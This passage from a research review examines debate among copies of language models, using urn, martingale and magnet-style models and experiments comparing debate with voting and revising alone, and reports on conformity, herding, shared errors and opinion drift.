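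An individual agent's expected belief in the correct answer can change between rounds when agents see different answers. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each starting with one ball of each color and reading its own answer and those of its two neighbors. If only agent 1 answers correctly at first, agent 3, on the opposite side, doesn't see that answer. Agent 3's belief in the correct answer drops to 0.2, while the others' beliefs are 0.4. In the next round, agent 3 can expect its belief to rise to 0.25, while agents 2 and 4 can each expect theirs to drop to 0.375. These changes cancel out, so the expected average over all four agents stays the same.

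The other requirement is that every answer counts for exactly one ball, however good the reasoning behind it. If an agent could recognize a sound argument, it would give that argument more weight, and its expected belief would rise.

### Why the group can do worse when the average stays the same

Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even when the average belief stays constant, because the vote's accuracy also depends on the agents making independent errors. On a yes-or-no question, five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time reach 68% accuracy by majority vote. Suppose that after talking, all five adopt the answer of one agent chosen at random. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, as the martingale requires, but the five votes are now identical, so the majority is also right only 60% of the time.

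If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the same herding raises the group's accuracy from 32% to 40%. Herding therefore lowers accuracy on questions that agents usually get right and raises it on questions they usually get wrong.

Agents in the urn model herd only partly. If they start with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, their belief in the right answer is between 0.3 and 0.8 after one round. Their expected belief is still exactly 0.6, but a new vote among the five agents is right 66.7% of the time on average, down from 68.3%. Batra and colleagues' language models came much closer to complete herding. After twelve rounds, three of them were worth barely more than one independent voter.

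The result also depends on how agents herd. If all five adopt the majority answer instead of a random agent's, each agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, and the group's stays at 68%. The debate therefore looks successful when compared with a single model, but it only reproduces a majority vote, with more computation.

### Measured accuracy with and without discussion

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate among five agents on seven sets of questions. The debate figures below come from the version in which every agent reads all the other agents' responses.

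| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote was more accurate than debate for both models, and longer debates were less accurate than shorter ones. For Qwen, nearly all of the loss was in mathematics. Accuracy on 100 arithmetic questions was 99% with the vote and 67% after five rounds of debate, and accuracy on school word problems fell from 94% to 83%. On the other five sets, the average was 69.1% for the vote and 68.6% for debate.

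Herding alone can't account for the arithmetic result, because complete herding would only have lowered the group's accuracy to a single agent's 81.4%. The individual agents also got worse, averaging 54.0% after the first round of discussion and staying near 50% after that. Choi and colleagues present the flat accuracy over later rounds as evidence for the martingale, but their curves begin after this first drop. Their more direct test supports the theorem better. They ran the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point and compared the agents' average accuracy before and after. The two figures differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in all six comparisons, which used formal logic questions.

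The gap between voting and debate was small for stronger models. On school word problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% with a vote and 93.7% after five rounds of debate. On three other sets of questions, three copies of GPT-4 scored 0.3 to 1.5 points lower after three rounds of debate than with a vote. On a fourth set, they scored 0.6 points higher after debate.

How a program extracts the final answer from a response can change whether debate or the vote scores higher. With an extraction method from earlier work, debate beat the vote on the word problems by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the gains that earlier studies attributed to debate may therefore come from misread answers.

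Choi and colleagues also changed how agents update. When agents kept any correct answer they reached, Qwen's accuracy averaged 82.9% after five rounds of debate, well above the simple vote. This rule requires an answer key, so the result only measures how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon correct answers. In a practical version, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer. Accuracy was then 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but still below the simple vote.

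Newer models seem to do better in debate than the urn model predicts. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no gain over the vote for copies of Qwen2.5-3B, as the martingale predicts, but a persistent gain for copies of Qwen3-4B, though on a narrower range of questions. They then showed agents a peer's reasoning with every mention of the answer removed. For both models tested this way, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and on both sets of questions, correct reasoning favored the right answer more than wrong reasoning of the same length did. The agents therefore responded to the quality of an argument as well as to the number of peers behind an answer.

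Debate can make the agents' vote more accurate and still eliminate correct minority answers. In another of their tests, Zhao and colleagues used four slightly altered versions of Qwen3-4B. Over five rounds, the accuracy of the vote rose from 72.3% to 76.3%, but the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. The debate corrected some of the first vote's errors, but on other questions every agent that started with the right answer abandoned it, so no later vote could select it.

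*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the theorems of Hu and Choi by arguing that debate is neutral when agents exchange answers symmetrically, but corrective when one response carries information that the others can recognize. Two other papers try to create this asymmetry. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses confidence scores, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses training in critique.

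### Where an objective would enter the models

Neither model gives the agents an objective. The agents only update on what they read, and no term in either formula rewards them for agreeing, being right or defeating a peer. Estornell and Liu do write debate as an optimization problem, but the designer does the optimizing, by editing the messages to make right answers most likely in the next round. The echo chamber follows from the agents' shared parameters and from their treating one another's answers as evidence.

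An echo chamber can therefore form without a shared objective, and removing the shared objective may not remove the echo chamber. But a shared objective could still do harm if, for example, an instruction to reach agreement makes agents give their peers' answers more weight. If agents in the urn model add two balls for each answer instead of one, their expected belief still doesn't change, but they herd faster. In the 60% example, the group's accuracy after one round falls to 65.7% instead of 66.7%. A shared objective could thus make an echo chamber worse without affecting the average accuracy of the individual agents.

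Opposed objectives could change how much evidence a peer's answer provides. If a debater must defend the answer 120 regardless of what it infers, that answer is equally likely under every concept. A reader who knows about the assignment should therefore ignore the answer and consider only the argument. This prevents false corroboration, but the reader also loses any information the debater's honest opinion would have provided.

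The result changes when agents don't discount the assigned answer. Suppose one of the five urn agents defends a side chosen by a coin flip, and the others count its answer as usual. After one round, an expected belief of 0.4 rises to 0.41, and one of 0.6 falls to 0.59. Uninformed dissent moves beliefs toward one half, which helps a group that is probably wrong and harms one that is probably right. A debater told to object can do better only if it finds better arguments when the majority is wrong than when it is right. Neither model lets an agent's objective affect the arguments it finds.

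## Experiments on same-goal debate with known answers

The urn model predicts that as identical agents debate, they will agree more but will not, on average, be right more often. This can be tested on questions with known answers. Three experiments from 2026 use such questions to compare debating agents with agents that revise alone.

### Ten copies debating or working alone

In the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, each team consisted of ten copies of one model, which answered a question and then revised their answers twice. The questions came from the mathematics set GSM-Hard and from MMLU-Hard, a selection of multiple-choice exam questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 of the mathematics problems. Every other combination of model and test used 100 questions, and each condition ran three times.

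In the debates, each agent saw its own last answer and those of its nine peers, with brief reasoning and a warning that the peers "may be wrong". In one control, the agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own last answer. In the other, they saw peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether a longer prompt alone does harm. The table gives the accuracy of a single agent and of each team's final vote.

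| Test | Model | Single agent | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
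| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Even showing agents unrelated reasoning beat debate in five rows. The unrelated reasoning may have helped a little by showing useful arithmetic or the right format, but if so, nine peers' reasoning about the actual problem should have helped more. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as much text as revising alone.

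Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% for a single agent to 58.8% with debate, but agents that revised alone improved just as much. Without the controls, debate would have looked like a success. It also did better than any vote on the first answers could have, because at least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems. The first prompt limited the working to four lines, so the later rounds may have helped mainly by giving the model more room to calculate.

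The lead for revising alone is not very robust either. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made Qwen's sampling more random, a routine change of settings, the six-point lead on MMLU-Hard disappeared. Revising alone then scored 60.0% and debate 61.7%. In mathematics, revising alone stayed slightly ahead, by 60.7% to 59.3%. Debate had no clear advantage at either setting.

### Three routes to failure

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to what they call sycophantic conformity, contextual fragility and consensus collapse. The peak figure for each is striking but somewhat misleading.

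Conformity, the rate at which agents adopted the most common answer among their peers, peaked at 85.5% for Qwen's agents on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as agents abandoning their own reasoning, but their appendices compute the rate over all agents, including those that held the common answer from the start. If the main figures are computed the same way, a team would score about 85.5% even if no agent changed its answer, since an average of 87.2% of the agents already agreed before they read anything from one another.

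The change in agreement is better evidence. On GSM-Hard, agreement among Qwen's agents rose from 58.4% in the first round to 83.5% after debate, compared with 73.0% after revising alone. Agreement among Llama's agents ended at 67.6% after debate and 46.5% after revising alone. On MMLU-Hard, debate mostly kept Qwen's agents from changing their answers. Their agreement rose only slightly from its initial 87.2%, while agreement fell among the agents revising alone.

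Contextual fragility means that a model loses track of correct reasoning when peers' messages fill its prompt. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers in this way and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna identified 100 cases that Ministral solved when revising alone but not in debate. In 56 of them, most of the debating agents had started with the right answer.

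This failure is serious, but it isn't an echo chamber. Ministral's agents agreed less after debate (42.3%) than after revising alone (55.2%) because they moved to different wrong answers. Unrelated reasoning also hurt this model, but later. In the other five combinations of model and test, agents abandoned 6.9% to 21.4% of their correct answers.

The third route, consensus collapse, occurs when at least one agent has the right answer but the vote does not choose it. The oracle gap, which measures this, peaked after debate at 32.3 percentage points, again for Ministral on GSM-Hard. At least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of those problems, but the vote chose it on only 20.7%. Debate does not always widen this gap. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was 13.7 to 24.3 points after debate, depending on the model, and 21.0 to 41.7 points after revising alone.

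Debating teams had a right answer to choose from on fewer questions, so the smaller gap after debate does not show that debate helped. At least one agent was right on 69.3% to 81.0% of the MMLU-Hard questions after debate, compared with 87.7% to 89.3% after agents revised alone. Some of these right answers will have been lucky guesses, since ten agents were choosing among four options. Even so, agents that read one another's responses explored fewer options, and on many questions none of them kept the right one.

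### Debate compared with a vote and with revising alone

Batra and colleagues compared debate among three copies of a model with two alternatives, voting on the first answers and revising answers without debate. Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge, moral judgment and safety, and 1,700 of them have a reference answer. For some of these, the reference answer is a desired behavior, such as refusing a harmful request, rather than a fact.

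Their formula for the effective number of voters in a team of three, 3 / (1 + 2ρ), follows from a standard result about averages. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of a vote and ρ the correlation between any two. The average of n votes then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of n_eff independent votes would have the variance σ² / n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

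n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for n = 3 is the formula above. The results below are for three rounds. "Contested" questions are those on which the first answers differed.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus revising alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
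| Effective voters after revising alone | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective voters after debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective voters after revising alone, contested questions | 2.34 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| Effective voters after debate, contested questions | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.33 |

A value of 1.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. Copies find the same questions hard, so even agents that never communicate are far from independent when measured over all questions. Restricting the analysis to contested questions removes much of this effect and makes the loss from debate clearer.

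A low n_eff does not by itself mean that the agents are wrong. Three agents that always agree have an n_eff of one, even if they are right 95% of the time.

The accuracy gains are small, and Llama's could be due to chance. They cover only questions where the software could read every answer. Counting unreadable first answers as wrong would have raised the apparent gain to about three points, an artifact much like the one Choi and colleagues found.

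Wrong unanimity rose from 6.6% to 9.8% for Qwen and from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama. It can rise even when accuracy improves, because a team with two wrong agents has already lost the vote. If the third agent adopts the wrong answer during debate, accuracy stays the same, but the team loses the disagreement that might have led someone to check the answer. After debate, about nine in ten of Qwen's wrong group answers were unanimous, as were 86% of Llama's. On knowledge questions, however, debate lowered Llama's accuracy from 75.7% to 71.6% and raised its wrong unanimity from 11.0% to 22.9%.

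Among teams that started split two to one and ended unanimously wrong, the final answer had been the initial majority's in 76% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, all three agents agreed on its answer after debate 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama, so copies of one model often reach a shared error on their own, and debate makes this more common.

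Teams were more likely to agree on a wrong answer in longer debates. After twelve rounds, between 40% and 57% of the teams debating contested questions had done so, depending on the model, compared with 9% to 21% of the teams revising alone. These estimates are rough because there were only about 45 teams per model.

The agents also considered a peer's described reliability, not only how many peers gave each answer. Batra and colleagues described a peer either as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public, and as having a strong or a poor record on similar questions. In all three models, the record affected the reader's preference more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Agents can therefore discount a weak source if told it is weak. In an ordinary debate among copies, they aren't given this information, and it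 wouldn't help them choose between peers because every copy has the same record.

### Why agents change their answers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked how many of the answer changes in a debate are caused by peers. They gave 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, which left 5,200 agent-question pairs to study. Starting from the same first answer, each agent then answered again in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the peers' answers, and after seeing both the answers and the reasoning behind them.

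| What the agent did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept its answer alone, but took a peer's after seeing only answers | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Took a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 (2.8%) | – | – | – |
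| Never changed | 1,687 (32.4%) | – | – | – |

More than half of the agents that changed their answers did so without any peers, so a study that counted every change in a debate as conformity would greatly overstate how often agents conform. The second row shows what Hao and colleagues call strict conformity, since those agents had no arguments to respond to. Slightly more of these changes made a wrong answer right than made a right answer wrong, which makes sense if the most common answer is somewhat more likely to be right. Among changes that required reading the reasoning, slightly more made a right answer wrong, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

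The boundaries between these groups are blurry. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, and an unsteady agent might keep its answer in that trial and change it in the next for reasons unrelated to its peers. The wording of the prompt also matters. On a separate science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

Reading peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate but did not improve the group's majority vote. On the contested questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the peers' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote scored 77.35% in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning made 107 group answers right and 107 others wrong, and it used 57% more text. Individual accuracy can rise without changing the majority vote when a dissenter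 joins a majority that is already right.

Hao and colleagues also measured how peers influence agents that were right and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. If three of the four peers agreed with such an agent, it switched to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time after reading their reasoning. If no peer agreed with it, it switched 95.9% of the time. That rate fell to 68.4% when the agent saw only the peers' answers, so reading the wrong arguments made switching more common. There were only 98 such isolated agents, but a debate needs them to expose a shared error.

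Among agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. To see how much support a right answer needs, Hao and colleagues showed 250 of these agents made-up sets of four peer answers. The agents ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was right and the other three gave the same wrong answer, 61.2% when two were right, and 89.2% when three were right.

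Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to follow their peers and prompted those agents to judge more independently. The agents then adopted fewer wrong answers from their peers but also fewer right ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The researchers could predict which agents would follow, but not whether following would be a mistake.

### Failed debates sorted by hand

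In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) read 100 failed debates and assigned each a cause. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions, which the researchers call collective delusion. In 17, the correct answer came up but wasn't chosen as the final answer. In the other 18, either a correct agent switched to a wrong consensus answer or the debate deteriorated into repetition and formatting problems.

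Mutual reinforcement is the most common pattern in failed debates, but the 65% figure doesn't measure how much harm discussion does. If every agent starts with the same mistake, the transcript will show them reinforcing it, even though a vote without discussion would also have failed. The sample also contains no successful debates, and it mixes failures from three debate methods, one of which tells a debater to disagree.

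Li and colleagues' accuracy results favor debate more than Choi and colleagues' do. Averaged over seven sets of text questions, the standard debate procedure with three agents scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than a vote among five independent answers for four of the five models, and 0.2 points lower for the fifth. The only closed model was GPT-4o-mini, and the largest of the others had 14 billion parameters.

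Li and colleagues also ran the design of Liang and colleagues, in which one debater is told to disagree and a judge decides. It scored below the standard procedure for all five models, by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues conclude that collaborative debate is more reliable than adversarial debate. But the two designs also differ in the number of agents, the number of rounds and how they reach a final answer, and Liang's debaters shared the aim of finding the correct answer. The effect also varied unexpectedly between models. On one set of mathematics problems, the adversarial design lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 75.0% to 40.6% but raised InternLM3-8B's from 74.4% to 76.4%. Something other than opposition probably caused such a large drop, perhaps how well the model handles the judge's role.

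In the three experiments with a control group, agents that debated differed from agents that worked alone only in what they read, so the extra agreement on errors must come from their peers' messages. The agents were not told to agree. Every team shared the aim of being right, so these experiments cannot show whether that aim also contributes to the agreement.

Bertalanič and Fortuna doubt that opposed roles would help. They expect that agents told to dissent would attack right answers as well as wrong ones, and that copies of the same model would keep making the same errors even with different instructions. They call these arguments speculative and did not test them.

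### Larger and newer models

The main experiments used models well below the frontier of late 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran two small extensions, each with 100 questions per test. With Qwen2.5-32B, a larger relative of their main model, agreement after debate on GSM-Hard was even higher, at 96.5%, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate scored 58.6%, compared with 63.0% for revising alone.

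Qwen3-8B, run in its reasoning mode, gave a different result. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90.0%, compared with 86.0% for a vote on the first answers and 87.0% for revising alone. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0%, slightly below the vote (73.0%) and revising alone (73.6%). The agents rarely changed their answers, with at most 6.1% doing so in a round. This is the study's clearest hint that debate may help models that reason at length first, but it comes from a single run.

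Hao and colleagues found that debate may have fewer disagreements to resolve with newer models. The copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, compared with 1,048 for GPT-4o. It was also harder to mislead in a test with one made-up peer, where a plausible wrong argument persuaded it 37.2% of the time, compared with 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus and 87.0% for GPT-4o. Hao and colleagues had picked cases in which GPT-4o looked easy to sway, so the comparison favors the other two models. All three followed a specific wrong argument more often than a wrong answer given without one.

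Results with larger open models are mixed. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares one copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with three agents that debate until they agree. Debate lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 50.9% on questions that combine several facts, raised it from 80.6% to 85.3% on a test of common-sense reading, and made almost no difference on moral judgments. With about 380 questions in each set, the two larger differences are close to the margin of error. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compares debate with voting under the same limit on computation. Debate is only slightly ahead on average, and many of its wins and losses cancel out.

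Other studies use scripted peer answers, which tests conformity but not debate. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) covers 23 open models. After reading that several peers all agreed on a different answer, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions where they had to recall a fact in their own words. Since most debate experiments use multiple-choice questions, they may understate how readily agents conform in ordinary use.

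A larger model can be more likely to give in to a majority than a smaller one. In *Silent Dissent*, 39% of Qwen3.6-27B agents gave in to a scripted majority, compared with 8% of agents using the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The share was 25% for a Gemma model and 90% for a Llama model.

Every frontier model tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also conformed to the group to some degree. The paper takes its method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who found in the 1950s that people often give up a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicts them. The effect was strong when the group's answer was close to what the model would have said on its own and negligible when it was far off. Ten peers often had no more influence than five. If the same holds in debate, agents should be most vulnerable to plausible errors, which copies of one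 model are likely to share.

No study in this group ran a same-goal debate with known answers among the strongest models of 2026. In the closest study, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family debated questions of opinion. Telling the models to seek common ground or to challenge the other side greatly changed how much agreement they expressed, but their final choice matched their first in over 92% of comparisons.

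## Experiments on opinions, biased judgments and creative tasks

Debate among identical agents makes them more likely to agree unanimously on wrong answers to factual questions. Developers also give groups of agents questions with no answer key, such as whether governments should subsidize electric cars. Some researchers have found echo chambers on these questions and others have found none, partly because they use "echo chamber" to mean three different outcomes.

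Suppose two agents play people who consider a problem minor and rate its seriousness at 2 and 4 out of 10. The model behind both agents, when given no role, rates it at 8. If the agents talk and end at 5 and 6, they have moved toward the model's default. If they end at 0 and 1, they have moved to an extreme. If both end at 3, their opinions have become less varied, although their average hasn't changed. These outcomes can occur together.

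### Political debates

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) used language models to write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters with opposed views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Agents playing these characters took turns speaking. Every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each cycle of turns. The ratings were kept out of the conversation, so agents did not see one another's. In some debates, a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", represented the model's default. Each result averages 40 debates, mainly with GPT-3.5.

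The default agent's ratings barely moved, and the partisans' ratings shifted toward them, mostly in the first cycle. On three of the four topics, the default agent's ratings were close to the Democratic agents', so the Republican agents' ratings shifted most. The same drift occurred without the default agent in the conversation. Two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other, and so did two Democratic agents. Like-minded people tend to become more polarized through discussion, as groups of Labour or Conservative supporters did in an experiment in England that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

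Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the model's own leaning caused the drift by changing that leaning. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers from a Republican agent, 20 to each of 100 political questions. The default agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many of the model's parameters they trained. When the original characters debated again on the retrained model, their ratings shifted the same way. The characters' instructions had not changed, so this is good evidence that the shared model matters. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drift came from talking, because it had no agents without a partner for comparison.

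In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) did find that agents grew more extreme. They replaced the broad topics with specific questions, such as whether a city should allow a polluting factory that would create jobs. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements. A separate model scored each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), and the researchers counted an echo chamber if the agents' average scores moved away from the neutral 4 over the debate. They ran each debate ten times, using Llama 3.2 for these tests.

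Two like-minded agents debating alone did not form an echo chamber. One of the two Republican agents often dropped its role and argued the other side. After a neutral agent joined, the Republican agents' views intensified only on illegal immigration, and the Democratic agents' views only on gun violence and abortion.

The neutral agent's presence can't be the whole explanation, since Taubenfeld and colleagues also added one to a pair of Republicans and saw moderation. Unlike them, Bandaru and colleagues instructed the partisans to influence the neutral agent. This gave two like-minded partisans a shared aim, but they had someone to persuade only when the neutral agent was present. Agents trying to persuade a listener may also state a view more forcefully without changing it, and a model that scores statements would record this as a stronger attitude. The two studies also used different models,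 questions and scoring methods, so only repeating the debates without the instruction to persuade could show whether it explains the different results.

### Opinion change with and without discussion

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) added the control that the earlier studies lacked. Ten copies of a model discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, and after each round they answered six survey questions that placed them between −1 (against) and +1 (in favor). In the control, the agents answered the same survey 20 times without talking.

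When the agents had firmly committed characters, all of them stayed on their assigned side without discussion, in each of the five models tested this way. With discussion, the results depended on the model:

- With Claude Opus 5, 40% of the agents no longer held their assigned side at the end, and the spread of opinion (its standard deviation) was 0.18, compared with 0.41 without discussion.
- With GPT-5.6 Sol, the spread was 0.39 instead of 0.58.
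- With GPT-4.1, the two camps stayed apart, and the average position of the camp in favor rose from 0.67 to 0.91.

In a panel of less committed agents, the spread among copies of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 when the agents only answered the survey, so the drop with discussion is not evidence of strong social influence. Copies of GPT-4.1 drifted apart to a spread of 0.60 without discussion, while discussion brought their spread down to 0.34.

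In the experiments by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, no group that started neutral became polarized. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) likewise finds no general movement to extremes. It reran a classic experiment in which discussion had pushed people further in the direction their group already favored. Across 24 versions with language-model agents, the average shift was −0.09 scale points, slightly opposite to the original effect. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran each condition only three to five times, and nearly all the figures here concern one policy issue. Still, the large differences between models could explain much of the conflict between earlier studies.

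### How a slight bias becomes a group norm

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a group can become more biased than any of its members. It adapts a physical model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors.

Suppose agents choose between two options, scored +1 and −1, and neither is correct. Let m be the average score, so m = 0 is an even split and m = 1 means that everyone chooses the first option. Three quantities determine what an agent does next:

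- Its bias b is its own pull toward the first option.
- Its conformity λ is the strength of the pull from each peer whose answer it reads. With z such peers, the total social pull is λzm.
- The noise T is the randomness in its choice. Okawa identifies it with the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely output.

The expected average in the next round is

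m′ = tanh[(λzm + b) / T],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. For small inputs, tanh(x) is close to x. If b is zero, a small majority m therefore becomes about (λz/T) × m after one round. When λz/T is below 1, the majority shrinks. When it is above 1, the majority grows each round until nearly everyone agrees, and a slight bias is enough to start the process.

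The table follows a large group whose members, answering alone, would choose the favored option 55% of the time (b/T = 0.1).

| Round | Favored option, λz/T = 0.5 | Favored option, λz/T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 | 59% | 80% |
| 4 | 59% | 93% |
| 5 | 59% | 97% |
| 6 | 60% | 98% |

In the right-hand column, the group moves toward the model's default and far past it, and loses nearly all its variety. The urn model predicts no such average drift, because its agents apply their bias only once, in their starting beliefs, whereas b acts on Okawa's agents again in every round.

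Real debates have only a few agents, so chance makes the change around the threshold gradual instead of sharp. Chance can also reverse the outcome. With λz/T = 2, if ten agents happen to vote six to four against the favored option in the first round, the formula predicts that the group will become nearly unanimous for the other option.

### Tests of Okawa's model

Okawa tested the model with choices that have no right answer. Agents picked one of two symbols, or decided whether "Jane" or "John" should get a task such as arranging food. Okawa added bias directly by raising the probability of one output. At low temperatures, groups of 11 agents reached near-total agreement even when the added bias was weak. Raising the temperature or letting each agent see fewer peers reduced the agreement.

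Agreement at a low temperature is weaker evidence of conformity than it looks. By the same formula, an agent with no peers and a bias of 0.1 chooses the favored option 55% of the time at T = 1 but 98% of the time at T = 0.05. Identical agents would then agree without reading one another's answers. The change from round to round is better evidence, and it followed the predicted curve. However, Okawa's estimates of conformity were positive for Llama and DeepSeek models and negative for GPT models on the task with names, yet a small GPT model also reached strong agreement on that task. Something other than conformity, such as the low temperature itself, may have produced that agreement.

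Mixing models weakened the biased consensus. As Okawa varied the added bias, final averages ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek), and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups with one copy of each. The formula predicted the mixed groups' results from conformity and bias values estimated only on the single-model groups. Some of this moderation would occur without discussion, because the average of three models with different leanings is milder than the most biased of them.

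Okawa also tried two realistic tasks over seven rounds. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed how to invest $10,000 in a diversified portfolio, read the other proposals and revised their own. At low temperatures, they quickly settled on portfolios concentrated in American stocks. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared a response from GPT-3.5 with one from GPT-4 and judged which was better. They converged on favoring their own model's responses, and at low temperatures they agreed less with human judges. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) reports a similar pattern for several judging biases, which grew in the first round of debate and showed little sign of shrinking later.

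As a remedy, Okawa gave the agents slightly different temperatures instead of a uniform 1.5. The measured bias fell from 0.918 to 0.898 in the investment task and from 0.895 to 0.876 in the judging task, while investment returns and judging accuracy rose slightly. All four differences could be due to chance, and the returns cover only five weeks of trading.

### Entrenched beliefs in strategy games

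*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh et al., 2025) used games with a provably best move to study how debate amplifies a group's first preference. In Fibonacci Nim, two players take turns removing objects from a pile, and each may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. Before a debate, the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate how often the model would choose each move. Whenever it chose one move more than half the time, three rounds of debate made that move even more likely, whether it was the best move or a losing one.

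Their explanation considers two agents at a time. Let p₀ be a move's initial probability and p its probability now. If both agents propose the move, they keep it. If only one does, they settle on it with probability p₀, so it wins the argument according to how popular it was at the start:

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)p₀.

Subtracting p from both sides gives

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(2p₀ − 1).

Whether a move's probability rises or falls depends only on whether its starting value, p₀, is above one half. A move that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 69% and 74% over three rounds, while one that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 31% and 26%. The formula does not include the quality of the arguments. It fitted the measured probabilities closely, with an average error of −2.5%, but it is only a rough model because its probabilities no longer add up to one when there are more than two possible moves.

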